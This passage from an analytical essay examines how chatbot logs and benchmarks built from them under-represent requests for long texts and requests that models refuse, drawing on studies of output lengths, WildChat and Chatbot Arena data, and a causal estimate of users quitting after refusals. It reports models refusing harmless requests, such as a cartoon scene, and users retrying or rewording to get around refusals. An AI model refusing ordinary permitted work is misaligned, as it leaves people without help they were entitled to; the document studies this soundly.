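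Long replies are also expensive. A model generates each token from the ones before it, so it cannot produce a whole reply in parallel. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o Long Output* gave this cost as the reason for charging $18 per million output tokens for an experimental model with a 64,000-token cap, compared with $15 for the ordinary GPT-4o. A company that runs a free chatbot therefore has a reason to prefer short replies, although the prices don't show whether any company trained its models to write less to save money.

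Que and colleagues measured what users would have received in 2024. They asked models for stories, essays and screenplays, first with no stated length and then with a minimum. The table gives the average word count for four of the models. LongWriter-GLM4-9B is one of the models that Bai and colleagues trained on long examples.

| Model | No stated length | At least 2,000 | At least 4,000 | At least 8,000 | At least 16,000 |
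|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1,121 | 1,636 | 1,949 | 1,613 | 1,368 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 941 | 2,380 | 3,846 | 5,471 | 5,549 |
| Yi-Large | 766 | 994 | 904 | 791 | 788 |
| LongWriter-GLM4-9B | 3,035 | 3,351 | 5,279 | 8,037 | 10,010 |

The 2,000-word limit was common but not universal, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote far more. GPT-4o would have written less for people who asked for 16,000 words than for people who asked for 4,000. Anyone who experimented with lengths could have learned that asking for more text didn't help and could even shorten the response.

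One attempt might not have shown this, because reply length also varies by chance. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, gave each model the same instruction five times. When they asked GPT-4o mini for a story in 100 chapters, its replies averaged 959 words with a standard deviation of 326.

### What users did instead

Someone who needed a 5,000-word text from one of these chatbots had five options, and each leaves a different trace.

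| What the user does | What the log contains | What a count of requested lengths would include |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for 5,000 words anyway | A long request, then a short reply or a refusal | One long text |
| Asks for 1,000 words | A short request | One short text |
| Asks for one section at a time | Perhaps a request for an outline, then several short requests | Several short texts |
| Types "continue" | A first request, then messages with almost no content | One text of the length stated in the first request, if any |
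| Does not ask | Nothing | Nothing |

Asking for a long text in parts worked well, which gave users a reason to do it. Bai and colleagues automated the method in a program called AgentWrite, which has a model plan the text as a series of paragraphs of 200 to 1,000 words, then write them one by one with the earlier paragraphs in its prompt. With it, GPT-4o could write about 20,000 words instead of 2,000. Its average quality score hardly changed, from 91.8 to 91.6 out of 100, although GPT-4o itself did the scoring. A patient user could have done the same by hand, and every message after the plan would look like an ordinary request for a short text.

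Some people who ask for a long text in parts state its total length. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) got around GPT models' limits on a single reply with a prompt for a story of more than 200,000 tokens in 20 parts. In a log of that conversation, the total length would appear in the first message. But if a novelist asks only for chapter one, a reader of the log can't tell how many chapters she has in mind.

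A message that says only "continue" makes no sense on its own, so a benchmark of single messages has to leave it out. The benchmark keeps the first request but loses the evidence that the user wanted more text than the model supplied.

A benchmark can miss requests for long texts even when users make them. For the chat portion of HelloBench, Que and colleagues picked 147 items from WildChat conversations in which the model had replied with more than 1,000 words. A request for 5,000 words therefore qualifies if that model wrote 1,200 words, but not if it wrote 800 or refused. A request's chance of inclusion depends on the model's ability, even if users don't adapt their requests to it.

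Selecting by what the user asked for avoids this problem. Bai and colleagues took 3,000 of their training instructions from WildChat by having GPT-4o identify requests that needed more than 2,000 words. They checked the selected instructions from all their sources by hand and found that over 95% did call for several thousand words. This check did not measure how many suitable requests GPT-4o missed.

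### What newer models can write

Some models no longer have the old limit on length. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 prompts that asked for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote an average of 1,241 words, while GPT-5 wrote 9,050 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 8,929. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 5,584 and Grok-4 only 2,765.

*StoryScope* (2026) found a similar divide with 10,272 prompts and an average target of 6,242 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 6,817 words and GPT-5.4 averaged 6,651. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 wrote about half the target. GPT-5.4's average includes large errors in both directions that offset each other. Its stories missed their individual targets by 40% on average, compared with 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

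Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, asked two more recent models for 10,000-word stories in a single reply. On the first attempt, GPT-5.6 Luna came within 20% of the target length 74% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 21% of the time. For stories of up to 100,000 words, Wan and Chen used a program that writes one chapter at a time and keeps notes on characters, past events and unresolved plot points. Asking for a text in parts is therefore still useful for novels, but not for reports.

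Writing too much is now a problem as well. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, models wrote briefs with a limit of 3,000 words. At medium reasoning effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded the limit in all 30 briefs and averaged 5,239 words, and Claude Opus 5 exceeded it in 27 of 30. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,333 words and never exceeded it. Maximum output lengths have also risen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* both list a maximum of 128,000 tokens, or about 83,000 words if the model uses none of them for reasoning.

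A text can reach the requested length and still be poor. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on seven tasks with target lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The tasks included writing a biography from a list of facts, analysing a sales table and correcting a computer program's style. The researchers built each task around answers fixed in advance, so they could check the output in detail.

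The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 54.56 out of 100 overall. Its score fell from 63.86 at 1,000 tokens to 42.28 at 8,000. The longer tasks also contained more facts to include or more lines to correct, so length alone may not explain the decline. For one model, Qwen3-32B, Xiao and colleagues attributed 12.4% of failures to wrong length and 30.4% to ignoring the harder parts of the instructions. All 23 models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

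For log-based benchmarks, the large differences between models matter more than the average improvement. The ranking in the earlier two-model example reversed because the models differed most on the type of request that the log under-sampled. Models still differ widely on long texts, since one model can write three times as much as another of the same generation for the same prompt. Whether logs also under-sample long texts depends on how much people want them.

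### Estimates of demand

Bai and colleagues found that more than 1% of the prompts in WildChat explicitly ask for over 2,000 words. WildChat contains a million conversations, so that is at least 10,000 requests that the chatbot almost certainly could not fulfill in one reply. Many users evidently had not learned the limit, or asked anyway.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output*, also tried to count requests that need a long reply but don't state a length. They wanted to show that research was neglecting long outputs. Of 104 papers on long texts at leading conferences in 2024, they found only two about writing them, while the rest concerned reading them. They compared the demand for each as follows:

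1. They collected 100,000 real user requests.
2. They measured the length of each input, using words for English and characters for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.
3. They gave each request to the language model Llama-3.3-70B, along with a few worked examples, and asked whether a suitable reply would exceed 2,000 words.
4. They then asked the model to choose a length range for the reply: under 2,000 words, 2,000 to 4,000, 4,000 to 8,000, 8,000 to 16,000, or more.
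5. For each range above 2,000 words, they compared the number of requests that needed an output of that length with the number that had an input of that length.

Long outputs were at least two to three times as common as equally long inputs in every range except the highest. Between 4,000 and 8,000 words, they were nearly 15 times as common. When the researchers repeated the analysis on WildChat, the ratio of long outputs to long inputs was more than five overall and nearly 20 between 4,000 and 8,000 words.

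These ratios are weak evidence of how common long requests are, because a ratio can be high when both numbers are small. In an invented log of 10,000 requests, 150 might need outputs of 4,000 to 8,000 words and 10 might have inputs that long, which gives a ratio of 15. Wu and colleagues warn that WildChat had no file upload, so its count of long inputs is probably too low. If file upload had added 40 long inputs to the invented log, the ratio would have been 3, even though users wanted just as many long outputs.

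The comparison also sets measured input lengths against Llama's predictions of how long a good reply should be. The instructions to Llama treat depth, complexity and multiple subtopics as signs of a long reply, and one worked example assigns 2,000 to 4,000 words to a request for the key differences between classical and quantum computing. Many people who ask that question would be happy with a few paragraphs. Wu and colleagues describe no comparison of Llama's predictions with human judgments.

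Errors of this kind matter a great deal when the true share is small. Let π be the share of requests that really need a long reply. Let t be the chance that the classifier flags such a request, and f the chance that it flags a request that doesn't need one. The share it flags is

tπ + f(1 − π)

The share of requests flagged is too high whenever false alarms outnumber misses, that is, when f(1 − π) is greater than (1 − t)π. With π = 2%, t = 80% and f = 5%, the classifier flags 1.6% + 4.9% = 6.5% of requests, more than three times the true share. If f is only 0.2%, it flags about 1.8%, slightly too few. A classifier that doesn't see the rest of the conversation is likely to miss messages such as "continue" or "now write the next section", because they look like short requests.

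If the classifier made no errors, the number of people who asked for a long text would be a lower bound on the number in that log who wanted one, because some people who wanted one asked for something shorter or didn't ask. The bound applies to people or separate needs, not to prompts, since one person may request the same report five times.

The lower-bound argument does not apply to the ratios that Wu and colleagues report. Users may also have held back long inputs, and a ratio can be too high or too low when its numerator and denominator are both too low. The share of long requests in the log isn't necessarily a lower bound either. It is below their share of latent demand only if long requests are less likely than the average request to be included in the log.

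*Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that WildChat's users asked for creative writing much more often than Copilot's, so they probably also want long texts more than chatbot users in general do. WildChat could therefore contain a larger share of long texts than a log from the wider public would, even if it under-samples the long texts its own users wanted.

### Two tests on existing logs

Researchers could use existing logs to learn more about requests for long texts. They could add up the text that users obtained over several turns, or compare the lengths users requested before and after a better model became available. None of the log studies described so far did either, though other studies may have.

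The first test would recover long texts that users obtained in pieces:

1. Find conversations in which a reply to a writing request is followed by "continue", "go on", "next chapter" or a similar message.
2. Group the replies that belong to the same text and remove any repeated passages.
3. Add up their lengths.
4. Compare these totals with the lengths of the individual replies and with any length the user stated at the start.

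For example, a first reply of 1,100 words followed by continuations of 900, 1,000 and 800 words makes a text of 3,800 words, but counting each reply separately would record four short texts. Replies to requests for successive sections of one outline could be combined in the same way, although grouping them correctly would be harder.

WildChat has plenty of material for this test. *WildChat* (2024) reports an average of 2.52 exchanges per conversation, and about 41% of conversations have more than one. Existing labels are too broad to replace the test. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies 40.4% of WildChat user messages as new requests, but that category includes related requests with different content, so "Write chapter two" could easily fall into it. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which uses a different set of conversations, classifies 57.0% of user messages as extending,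 deepening or building on the previous task. That category includes "continue", but also a follow-up question about a recipe.

The total length shows how much text a user obtained, which may differ from how much they originally wanted. Someone who enjoys an interactive story may type "continue" for an hour without having wanted a 20,000-word text. Another user may want a long report but give up after two continuations. Checking whether each reply stopped mid-sentence would help, because a user who continues after a cut-off reply is more likely to be working around a length limit.

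The second test would look for requests that users had held back:

1. Extract explicit lengths from requests, including numbers of pages and chapters.
2. Find the date when users gained access to a model that writes longer texts.
3. For people who used the service both before and after that date, calculate the change in the share of writing requests that ask for more than, say, 2,000 words.
4. Subtract the change over the same period among similar users who still had only the old model.

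If the share rose from 1.0% to 2.5% among users with the new model and from 1.0% to 1.3% among the others, the estimated effect would be 1.2 percentage points. Following the same people rules out newcomers as the cause of the change, and the comparison group accounts for seasons, news and general trends. The estimate would still be wrong if people switched to the new model because they already had a long text to write.

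Researchers should set the starting date at the point in the log when replies to long requests became longer, not when the cap was raised. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o could produce up to 16,384 tokens, but it never averaged as much as 2,000 words in HelloBench, so users would have had little reason to change their requests.

The public data are poorly suited to this test. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports that WildChat's hashed IP addresses identify users far less reliably than Copilot's logins and cookies. The late spikes of automated traffic also begin around the time models with higher caps arrived. Finally, WildChat-4.8M ends in July 2025, a month before OpenAI released GPT-5, which came close to the lengths users requested in *Lost in Stories*.

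Companies have better records. When OpenAI began testing a long-output version of GPT-4o in 2024, VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches experimental GPT-4o Long Output model with 16X token capacity* reported that the trial would last a few weeks and provide data on how well longer outputs met users' needs. Participants in such a trial probably want long outputs more than most users do, so even a large increase in their requests for long texts would not show how much requests would increase among all users.

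A rise in long requests would be good evidence that some users had held them back, but a lack of change would be harder to interpret. Users may not have needed longer texts, may not have noticed that the new model could write them, or may have kept their old habits. The test would therefore have to run for months after the new model arrived.

Running both tests on the same log would help explain any rise in long requests. If "continue" messages and section-by-section requests fell by a similar amount of text, users had probably already been getting long texts in pieces. Without such a fall, the new requests would more likely be for texts that people had previously written themselves, obtained elsewhere or done without.

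## What refusals do to the record of requests

A refused request stays in the log, because the service stores the message together with the reply. If someone asks for a violent scene in a crime novel and the chatbot refuses, the log still contains the request. But a single refusal may be enough to put that person off asking again, whereas it takes a few attempts to notice that a chatbot only writes short texts.

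Refusals make a log under-sample a type of request only through what people do afterward. The user may close the conversation without sending the follow-up messages an answer would have prompted, avoid similar requests in later conversations, or leave the service. The log's publisher or a benchmark maker may also remove the refused conversation, as K-Bench did with 22 sessions.

How much a benchmark loses to refusals depends on what users do next. A benchmark that uses only opening messages loses nothing when a refused user closes the conversation, because the opening message is already in the log. If the user decides never to ask for such a thing again, the benchmark loses every similar request they would have made. Refusals can also add prompts to a log, because some people send the request again.

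### How models learn to refuse

Policy refusals are mostly a product of training. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes two or more replies to the same prompt.
2. People compare the replies, following the developer's guidelines. For a request to help with a crime, the guidelines tell them to prefer a refusal.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these preferences.
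4. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that its replies get higher predicted scores.

Because the chatbot learns from examples, it can also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Many services add filters outside the model. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025) examined the published rules of 14 generative AI tools and found that seven disclosed automated filters and five described training their own models to be safer.

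Capability refusals usually have a simpler cause, such as a missing tool. Users may still confuse them with policy refusals, since "I can't help with that" could refer to a rule or a missing tool. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort refusals by whether the reply gives no reason or cites a lack of capability, the developer's rules, or ethics. The last two are both grounds for a policy refusal. When they gave 16 models 200 harmful prompts, most of the models mainly cited ethics.

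### A natural experiment in existing logs

To measure the effect of a refusal, a researcher needs to know what the user would have done if the model had answered. Comparing conversations where the model refused with ones where it answered is misleading because the prompts differ. Someone who types an insult to see what happens may leave after one reply, whether or not the model refuses.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoided much of this problem by using the randomness of language models. A chatbot's wording depends partly on chance, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In WildChat, one request for an episode of a cartoon series, in which a character hypnotises her cousin, appears word for word in ten conversations with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The model refused nine times and answered once. If chance alone determined which conversation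 got the answer, the average differences in what users did next, across many such cases, would be effects of the refusals.

Kireyev applied this idea to 15 models in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Four of the models appear in two pools of conversations, which makes 19 combinations of model and pool. In every pool, the analysis used only opening messages that OpenAI's moderation system scored above 0.01 for risk. Some WildChat pools are general samples, and others contain only messages above this threshold. A language model labelled each first reply as a refusal or not, without separating policy refusals from capability refusals. Since the prompts were selected for risk, most refusals were probably policy refusals.

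For each conversation, let

- T be 1 if the first reply was a refusal and 0 if it was not;
- Y be 1 if the user sent another message in the same conversation and 0 if not;
- X be a description of the opening message, made up of its risk score and 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning.

Write Y(1) for what the user does after a refusal and Y(0) for what the same user would do after an answer. The quantity of interest is the average effect among the conversations that the model refused:

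τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

The log contains Y(1) for these conversations but never Y(0), which has to come from similar conversations that the model answered.

Matching is one way to estimate it. Kireyev paired each refused message with an answered one that had nearly the same meaning and risk score, then averaged the difference in Y over the pairs. In one pair, two conversations with Vicuna-13B began with an identical request for a gangster's speech. The refused user left, while the user who got an answer continued. Matching is easy to understand but leaves out most of the data. Vicuna-13B refused 537 of the messages above the threshold, and close matching produced only 61 pairs.

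The main estimates come from a doubly robust estimator, which uses every conversation. It needs two predictions for each opening message: m(X), the chance that the user would send another message after an answer, and e(X), the chance that the model would refuse. With N refused conversations, the estimate is

τ̂ = (1/N) × [ Σ_refused (Y − m(X)) − Σ_answered w(X)·(Y − m(X)) ], where w(X) = e(X) / (1 − e(X))

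The paper's worked example uses this version, which reproduces the published result. The main text gives a related formula for the average effect over all conversations.

The first sum compares what refused users did with what the model m predicts they would have done after an answer. The second sum corrects m by checking it against conversations that did get an answer. It gives the most weight to messages the chatbot was likely to refuse, since these most resemble the refused ones.

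Two of the conversations about the hypnotised cousin illustrate the calculation. In the refused conversation, m(X) was 0.293 and the user sent nothing more, so it adds 0 − 0.293 = −0.293 to the total. In the answered conversation, m(X) was 0.371 and e(X) was 0.497, which gives a weight of 0.497/0.503 = 0.988. This user also sent nothing more, so the conversation adds −0.988 × (0 − 0.371) = +0.367. This offsets some of the apparent loss, because the prediction was too high for this user even without a refusal. The prompts are identical, but the two values of m(X) differ because Kireyev trained several versions of each prediction model so that none was used on a conversation it had been trained on.

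The estimator is called doubly robust because, in large samples, only one of the two predictions has to be right. If m is right, the second sum averages zero and the first gives the effect. If e is right, the weighted answered conversations have the same mix of prompts as the refused ones, so the errors in m cancel out. Neither prediction corrects for anything missing from X that affects both the refusal and the user's next step, such as a detail of wording that the 1,024 numbers don't capture.

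### How many users stop after a refusal

Thirteen of the 19 combinations gave reasonably precise estimates. In seven of them, a refusal clearly reduced the share of users who sent another message, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The shares in the table follow from Kireyev's estimates and a separate analysis of labelling errors in the same paper.

| Model and pool | Would send another message after an answer | Sent another message after a refusal | Loss in percentage points (95% interval) |
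|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, targeted) | 34% | 17% | 17.4 (6.5 to 28.3) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, targeted) | 27% | 14% | 13.4 (7.1 to 19.7) |
| Vicuna-33B (LMSYS) | 30% | 18% | 11.9 (7.7 to 16.0) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, targeted) | 31% | 21% | 9.8 (4.9 to 14.8) |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | 18% | 10% | 7.6 (2.7 to 12.6) |
| Vicuna-13B (LMSYS) | 30% | 22% | 7.1 (1.4 to 12.7) |
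| GPT-4o (WildChat, targeted) | 10% | 7% | 2.9 (1.5 to 4.4) |

For the two oldest GPT-4 versions, a refusal roughly halved the chance that the user would send another message, but most of these users would have stopped after one reply anyway.

Adjusting for prompts makes a large difference for some models. Among users of Koala-13B, another early open model, the raw gap in continuation between refused and answered conversations was 21 points. After adjustment it was 3 points, with an interval that just includes zero. Koala mostly refused prompts from people who seldom continued the conversation, whatever the reply. An analyst who used the raw gap would have overestimated the effect of the refusals about sevenfold.

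Koala-13B is one of six combinations without a clear effect, but not all six are evidence that refusals do no harm. For GPT-4.1 mini, fewer than 2% of users would have sent another message after an answer, so refusals could lower that share by less than two points. Programs probably produced many of the 20,690 conversations in that pool, which came from only 1,017 addresses. For GPT-4o mini in the targeted sample, the interval runs from a loss of 11.5 points to a gain of 1.8. GPT-3.5 Turbo has the only sizeable positive estimate, a gain of 8.2 points, but its interval runs from a loss of 5.9 to a gain of 22.2.

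Kireyev takes the two GPT-4o results as evidence that the loss from a refusal depends on who is using the model. That is plausible but not well established. The losses of 7.6 and 2.9 points are closer in relative terms, at 42% and 29% of the messages that would have followed an answer. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between them is about −0.5 to 9.9 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

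Labelling errors matter more for small effects than for large ones. Using only a second classifier's labels, Kireyev still found losses of 2.1 to 13.8 points in six of the seven combinations. Vicuna-13B's loss shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The intervals in this check are too narrow because they don't account for some people contributing many conversations.

This natural experiment is also least able to measure the most predictable refusals. Llama-2-13B-chat refused 68% of the messages above the risk threshold, and for nearly half of them the predicted chance of refusal was over 0.9. Too few similar messages got an answer to allow a precise comparison. These predictable refusals are the most likely to keep requests out of later logs, because users can learn most easily from a model that refuses the same thing every time.

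### A lost message is different from a lost request

Kireyev measured whether users sent another message in the same conversation but did not track their later conversations. The results therefore show a loss of messages within conversations, but not whether users also made fewer requests later.

Most of the follow-ups lost when a model refuses a request would have added little to the variety of requests in the log. In a sample of follow-ups to answered requests, 83% repeated or refined the original request and only 8% introduced a new topic. The missing messages are therefore mainly ones like "make it funnier", which modify a request already in the log. Their absence matters for benchmarks built from longer conversations, where the prefix includes earlier turns, but hardly at all for those built from opening messages.

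When users continued after a refusal, 78% of the follow-ups that contained any text repeated the refused request, reworded it or tried to get around the refusal, and 10% changed the subject. Continued use after a refusal is therefore a poor sign of satisfaction, and some of it adds copies of the refused request to the log.

People can also leave a conversation and try again in a new one. One GPT-4 Turbo user submitted nearly the same hypothetical question about a war game twice in a month. The user abandoned the conversation where the model refused and continued the one where it answered. This pair counts towards the loss in Kireyev's matching, even though the log contains both of the user's opening messages.

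Such repetition is common. In the three largest targeted samples from WildChat, 77% to 84% of the matched pairs came from the same address. Repeats by the same person do not explain the loss for GPT-4 Turbo, because the loss was larger when Kireyev compared only pairs from different addresses. But a refused user in that comparison could still have tried again in another conversation.

WildChat's timestamps and hashed IP addresses would allow a more direct test. A researcher could take people who sent near-identical prompts, group them by whether the first reply was a refusal, and count their requests of the same type over the following month. Leaving out the first few days would exclude most immediate retries. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people who got an answer may not have needed to ask again, and IP addresses don't reliably identify individuals.

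### What is known about later behaviour

In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed people across conversations. Thirty-six undergraduates donated their full ChatGPT histories, which contained 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. The researchers labelled some replies as "stated limitations". Their examples are capability refusals, such as a reply that ChatGPT has no access to current events.

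Weeks in which ChatGPT stated more limitations tended to be followed by weeks with fewer messages. Yet students who received more of these replies had used ChatGPT for longer. The first result is consistent with the replies discouraging students, but a heavy assignment could also lead to many requests of every kind one week and few the next. The second may arise because people who use a chatbot for longer encounter more refusals.

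The estimate for length of use is particularly fragile because it is based on 23 predictors and only 36 students. The analysis also counts the end of every history as the point when the student stopped using ChatGPT, though no history could continue past the date of donation. The study gives little reason to conclude that refusals shorten or lengthen use.

Individual conversations in the study show more clearly how refusals affect a log. One student asked ChatGPT to explain why it was qualified for a job in a residential building, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question, received an outline and requested a sample answer, leaving three versions of the same need in the log. Another student asked for a comparison of two pages from a colouring book, learned that ChatGPT couldn't see them, replied with an insult and ended the conversation,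 leaving only one version.

Experiments can vary refusals more cleanly, but the available ones measure opinions. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions with prepared replies. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals, and some groups also saw a reason for each refusal, such as conflicting information. The other replies were an even mix of true and deliberately false answers.

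Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. Refusals without a reason averaged about 1.2, whether there were two or four. Adding a reason raised the average to 1.91 with two refusals but only to 1.41 with four, and the second increase was not statistically significant. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

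Despite this, the groups did not differ significantly in their overall rating of the system. The rating combined 13 questions, including whether participants intended to use the system in future. However, people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. If such people are more likely to leave a chatbot that refuses, its log will gradually lose their requests on every subject.

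The experiment is weak evidence about behaviour because participants did not choose the questions, could not rephrase them and had no practical use for the answers. It also tested only capability refusals to harmless questions, and people seem to dislike policy refusals more. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) classified the replies in 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' replies.

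| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Capability refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Policy refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Capability refusals won 13% of the time against an ordinary answer, and policy refusals won 4%. These figures are not adjusted for differences between the prompts, so they do not isolate the effect of the refusal. They are also weak evidence about whether people ask again, because Pasch excluded conversations with more than one user message, which removed everyone who retried in the same conversation. When one Arena model refuses, the user often has an answer from the other, and so has less reason to give up than with a single chatbot.

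Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, fitted a statistical model to Arena data. In their model, the prospect of a refusal can influence whether people send a risky prompt and which language model they prefer. They conclude that strict moderation by proprietary models allows weaker open models to compete for risky prompts. If so, a strict service's log will under-sample those prompts because some people take them elsewhere. This conclusion depends on the statistical model being right, since the study did not follow the same people between services.

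Policy refusals may also discourage requests in a way that capability refusals do not. Asking a text-only chatbot for a picture takes a minute at most, but a request that breaks the rules could put the user's account at risk. Of the 14 tools in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, five linked account restrictions specifically to problematic content and three sent warnings to users. The study also analysed 130 Reddit discussions about moderation in creative work. A University of Chicago article about the study quotes a user who was "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not using it".

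That comment clearly describes requests held back, including harmless ones that the model might have answered, but it comes from one person. People who post about moderation are likely to have had bad experiences with it, so the discussions cannot show how common this reaction is.

### Quitting and retrying in numbers

An invented example shows how much depends on what people do next. Someone has ten occasions to make a certain type of request, and the model refuses it with probability 0.6. Suppose half of all refusals put the person off for good. Each request then has a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 chance of being the last, so the chance of still asking falls by 30% from one occasion to the next. The expected number of requests in the log is

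1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁹ = (1 − 0.7¹⁰) / 0.3 ≈ 3.2

Now suppose that nobody quits and that half of all refusals lead to one retry. The expected number of requests is 10 + 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 13. The needs and the refusal rate are the same in both cases, but the first log contains about a third as many requests as needs, and the second contains 30% more requests than needs.

To see what this does to a benchmark, suppose this type makes up 10% of all needs. Every other need produces exactly one prompt, which the model always handles well. A refusal counts as a failure, and the model being tested refuses as often as the old one.

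| What users do after a refusal | Share of this type in the log | Success rate on the log |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once on every occasion | 10.0% | 94.0% |
| Half of refusals end all asking | 3.5% | 97.9% |
| Half of refusals lead to one retry | 12.6% | 92.4% |

The true success rate is 94.0%. Quitting makes the model look better than it is, and retrying makes it look worse.

Retrying and giving up can both occur in the same log. If half of refusals lead to one retry and one in ten ends all further asking, the person is expected to ask on 7.7 of the ten occasions and to send 1.3 prompts each time. The total is 10.0 prompts, so the overcount from retries and the undercount from giving up almost exactly cancel out. The log would still contain too many requests from persistent people and too few from those who gave up.

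The direction of the bias therefore has to be measured, and the published studies do not settle it. Kireyev's results show that many people stop within a conversation and that others press on, but the calculation also requires knowing how likely people are to quit across conversations and how often they retry in new ones. A benchmark maker can reduce the effect of retries by removing near-duplicate prompts from the same user, but cannot recover the requests that people would have made if they had not quit.

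### Refused requests that belong in a safety test

Some refused requests can be rare in a usefulness benchmark without making it worse. If someone asks for help with a serious crime, a refusal is the right reply, and a benchmark that counted it as a failure would reward the least safe model. Such prompts belong in a safety test. Of the 200 harmful prompts in the study by Li and colleagues, 68 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and the rest from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. The 16 models in the study complied fully in 17% of cases and partly in another 4%.

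When some people stop making harmful requests after a refusal, a safety test drawn from later logs will contain fewer attempts by those who give up easily and a larger share by those who persist. This may suit a developer who wants difficult cases, but it would distort an estimate of how often ordinary users ask for something harmful.

Harmless requests that models refuse should stay in the usefulness benchmark, with the refusal counted as a failure. The cartoon about the hypnotised cousin probably belongs there. Separating these requests from harmful ones takes judgment, and a moderation score is a poor substitute for it. In Kireyev's data, the cartoon request scored 0.183, while a medical exam question about a facial nerve and a request for a program to destroy the world both scored about 0.012.

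## What services and benchmark makers leave out

A service's features and rules affect who uses it and what they can ask for. The log's publisher and the benchmark maker then remove some of what users typed. Some of these steps add to the bias from users' own choices about what to type, and others partly offset it.

### What the service lets people ask

A service without file upload records few requests about files. Most of K-Bench's opening messages came with files, whereas WildChat's users had to paste any document into a text box. *WildChat* reports that their messages averaged 296 tokens. By late 2025, the average request on OpenRouter, which gives developers and individuals access to hundreds of models, had more than 6,000 input tokens, and programming requests often exceeded 20,000 (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025, *State of AI*). OpenRouter counts everything sent to the model,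 including earlier turns, so its figures are not directly comparable with WildChat's. Still, the twentyfold gap suggests that WildChat contains few of the requests people now make about long documents and large programs.

WildChat's GPT-4 Turbo accepted up to 128,000 tokens of input but could produce only 4,000 tokens of output, so the service suited long inputs better than long outputs. Lin and colleagues think the large input limit helps explain why queries in WildBench average 979 characters, compared with 406 in Arena-Hard. WildChat's researchers also suspended its GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for budget reasons, so the log for those months contains only requests to GPT-3.5.

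Login rules affect who uses a chat service. WildChat was free and required no account. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) suggest in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that this may have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries without ChatGPT and people who wanted to push the model towards prohibited content. The users' locations fit the second suggestion, since 30% of their IP addresses are in Russia, China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. An open service can therefore record needs that are mostly missing from a company's own logs.

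People's reasons for visiting a service also affect what they ask. In an arena, they come to compare models, and *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* argues that acting as an evaluator leads to very different conversations. Someone testing two chatbots may ask a riddle whose answer they already know. That prompt serves only the test, so it adds to the log without reflecting latent demand for riddles. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat logs, found a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and a cluster of Midjourney prompts in WildChat. The two services also had different audiences, so the arena format may not explain the difference.

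### Consent and the removal of flagged conversations

WildChat's users had to agree twice to the publication of their conversations before they could reach the chatbot, which gave anyone with a confidential contract to summarise a good reason to go elsewhere. OpenAI's usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), excluded users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, along with minors, logged-out users, deleted conversations and banned accounts. These exclusions probably remove a disproportionate number of sensitive or prohibited requests, because such requests are among the reasons people delete conversations and companies ban accounts.

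The timing of consent may matter even more. ShareGPT contains conversations that people chose to share afterwards, when they could leave out anything embarrassing, whereas WildChat users agreed in advance. OpenAI's moderation system flagged 0.16% of user messages in ShareGPT, 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat.

The publisher can also filter the log. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the non-toxic public version of WildChat-4.8M leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. In WildChat's first release, a conversation counts as toxic if either of two classifiers flags any message in it, including the chatbot's replies. Under that rule, a borderline request for a violent scene may stay in the log if the model refused but be removed if the model wrote the scene.

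The rule also removes a larger share of long conversations, because they contain more messages that could be flagged. If each message had an independent 3% chance of being flagged, the rule would remove 6% of conversations with one exchange and 46% of those with ten. Flags tend to cluster in particular conversations, so the real difference is probably smaller.

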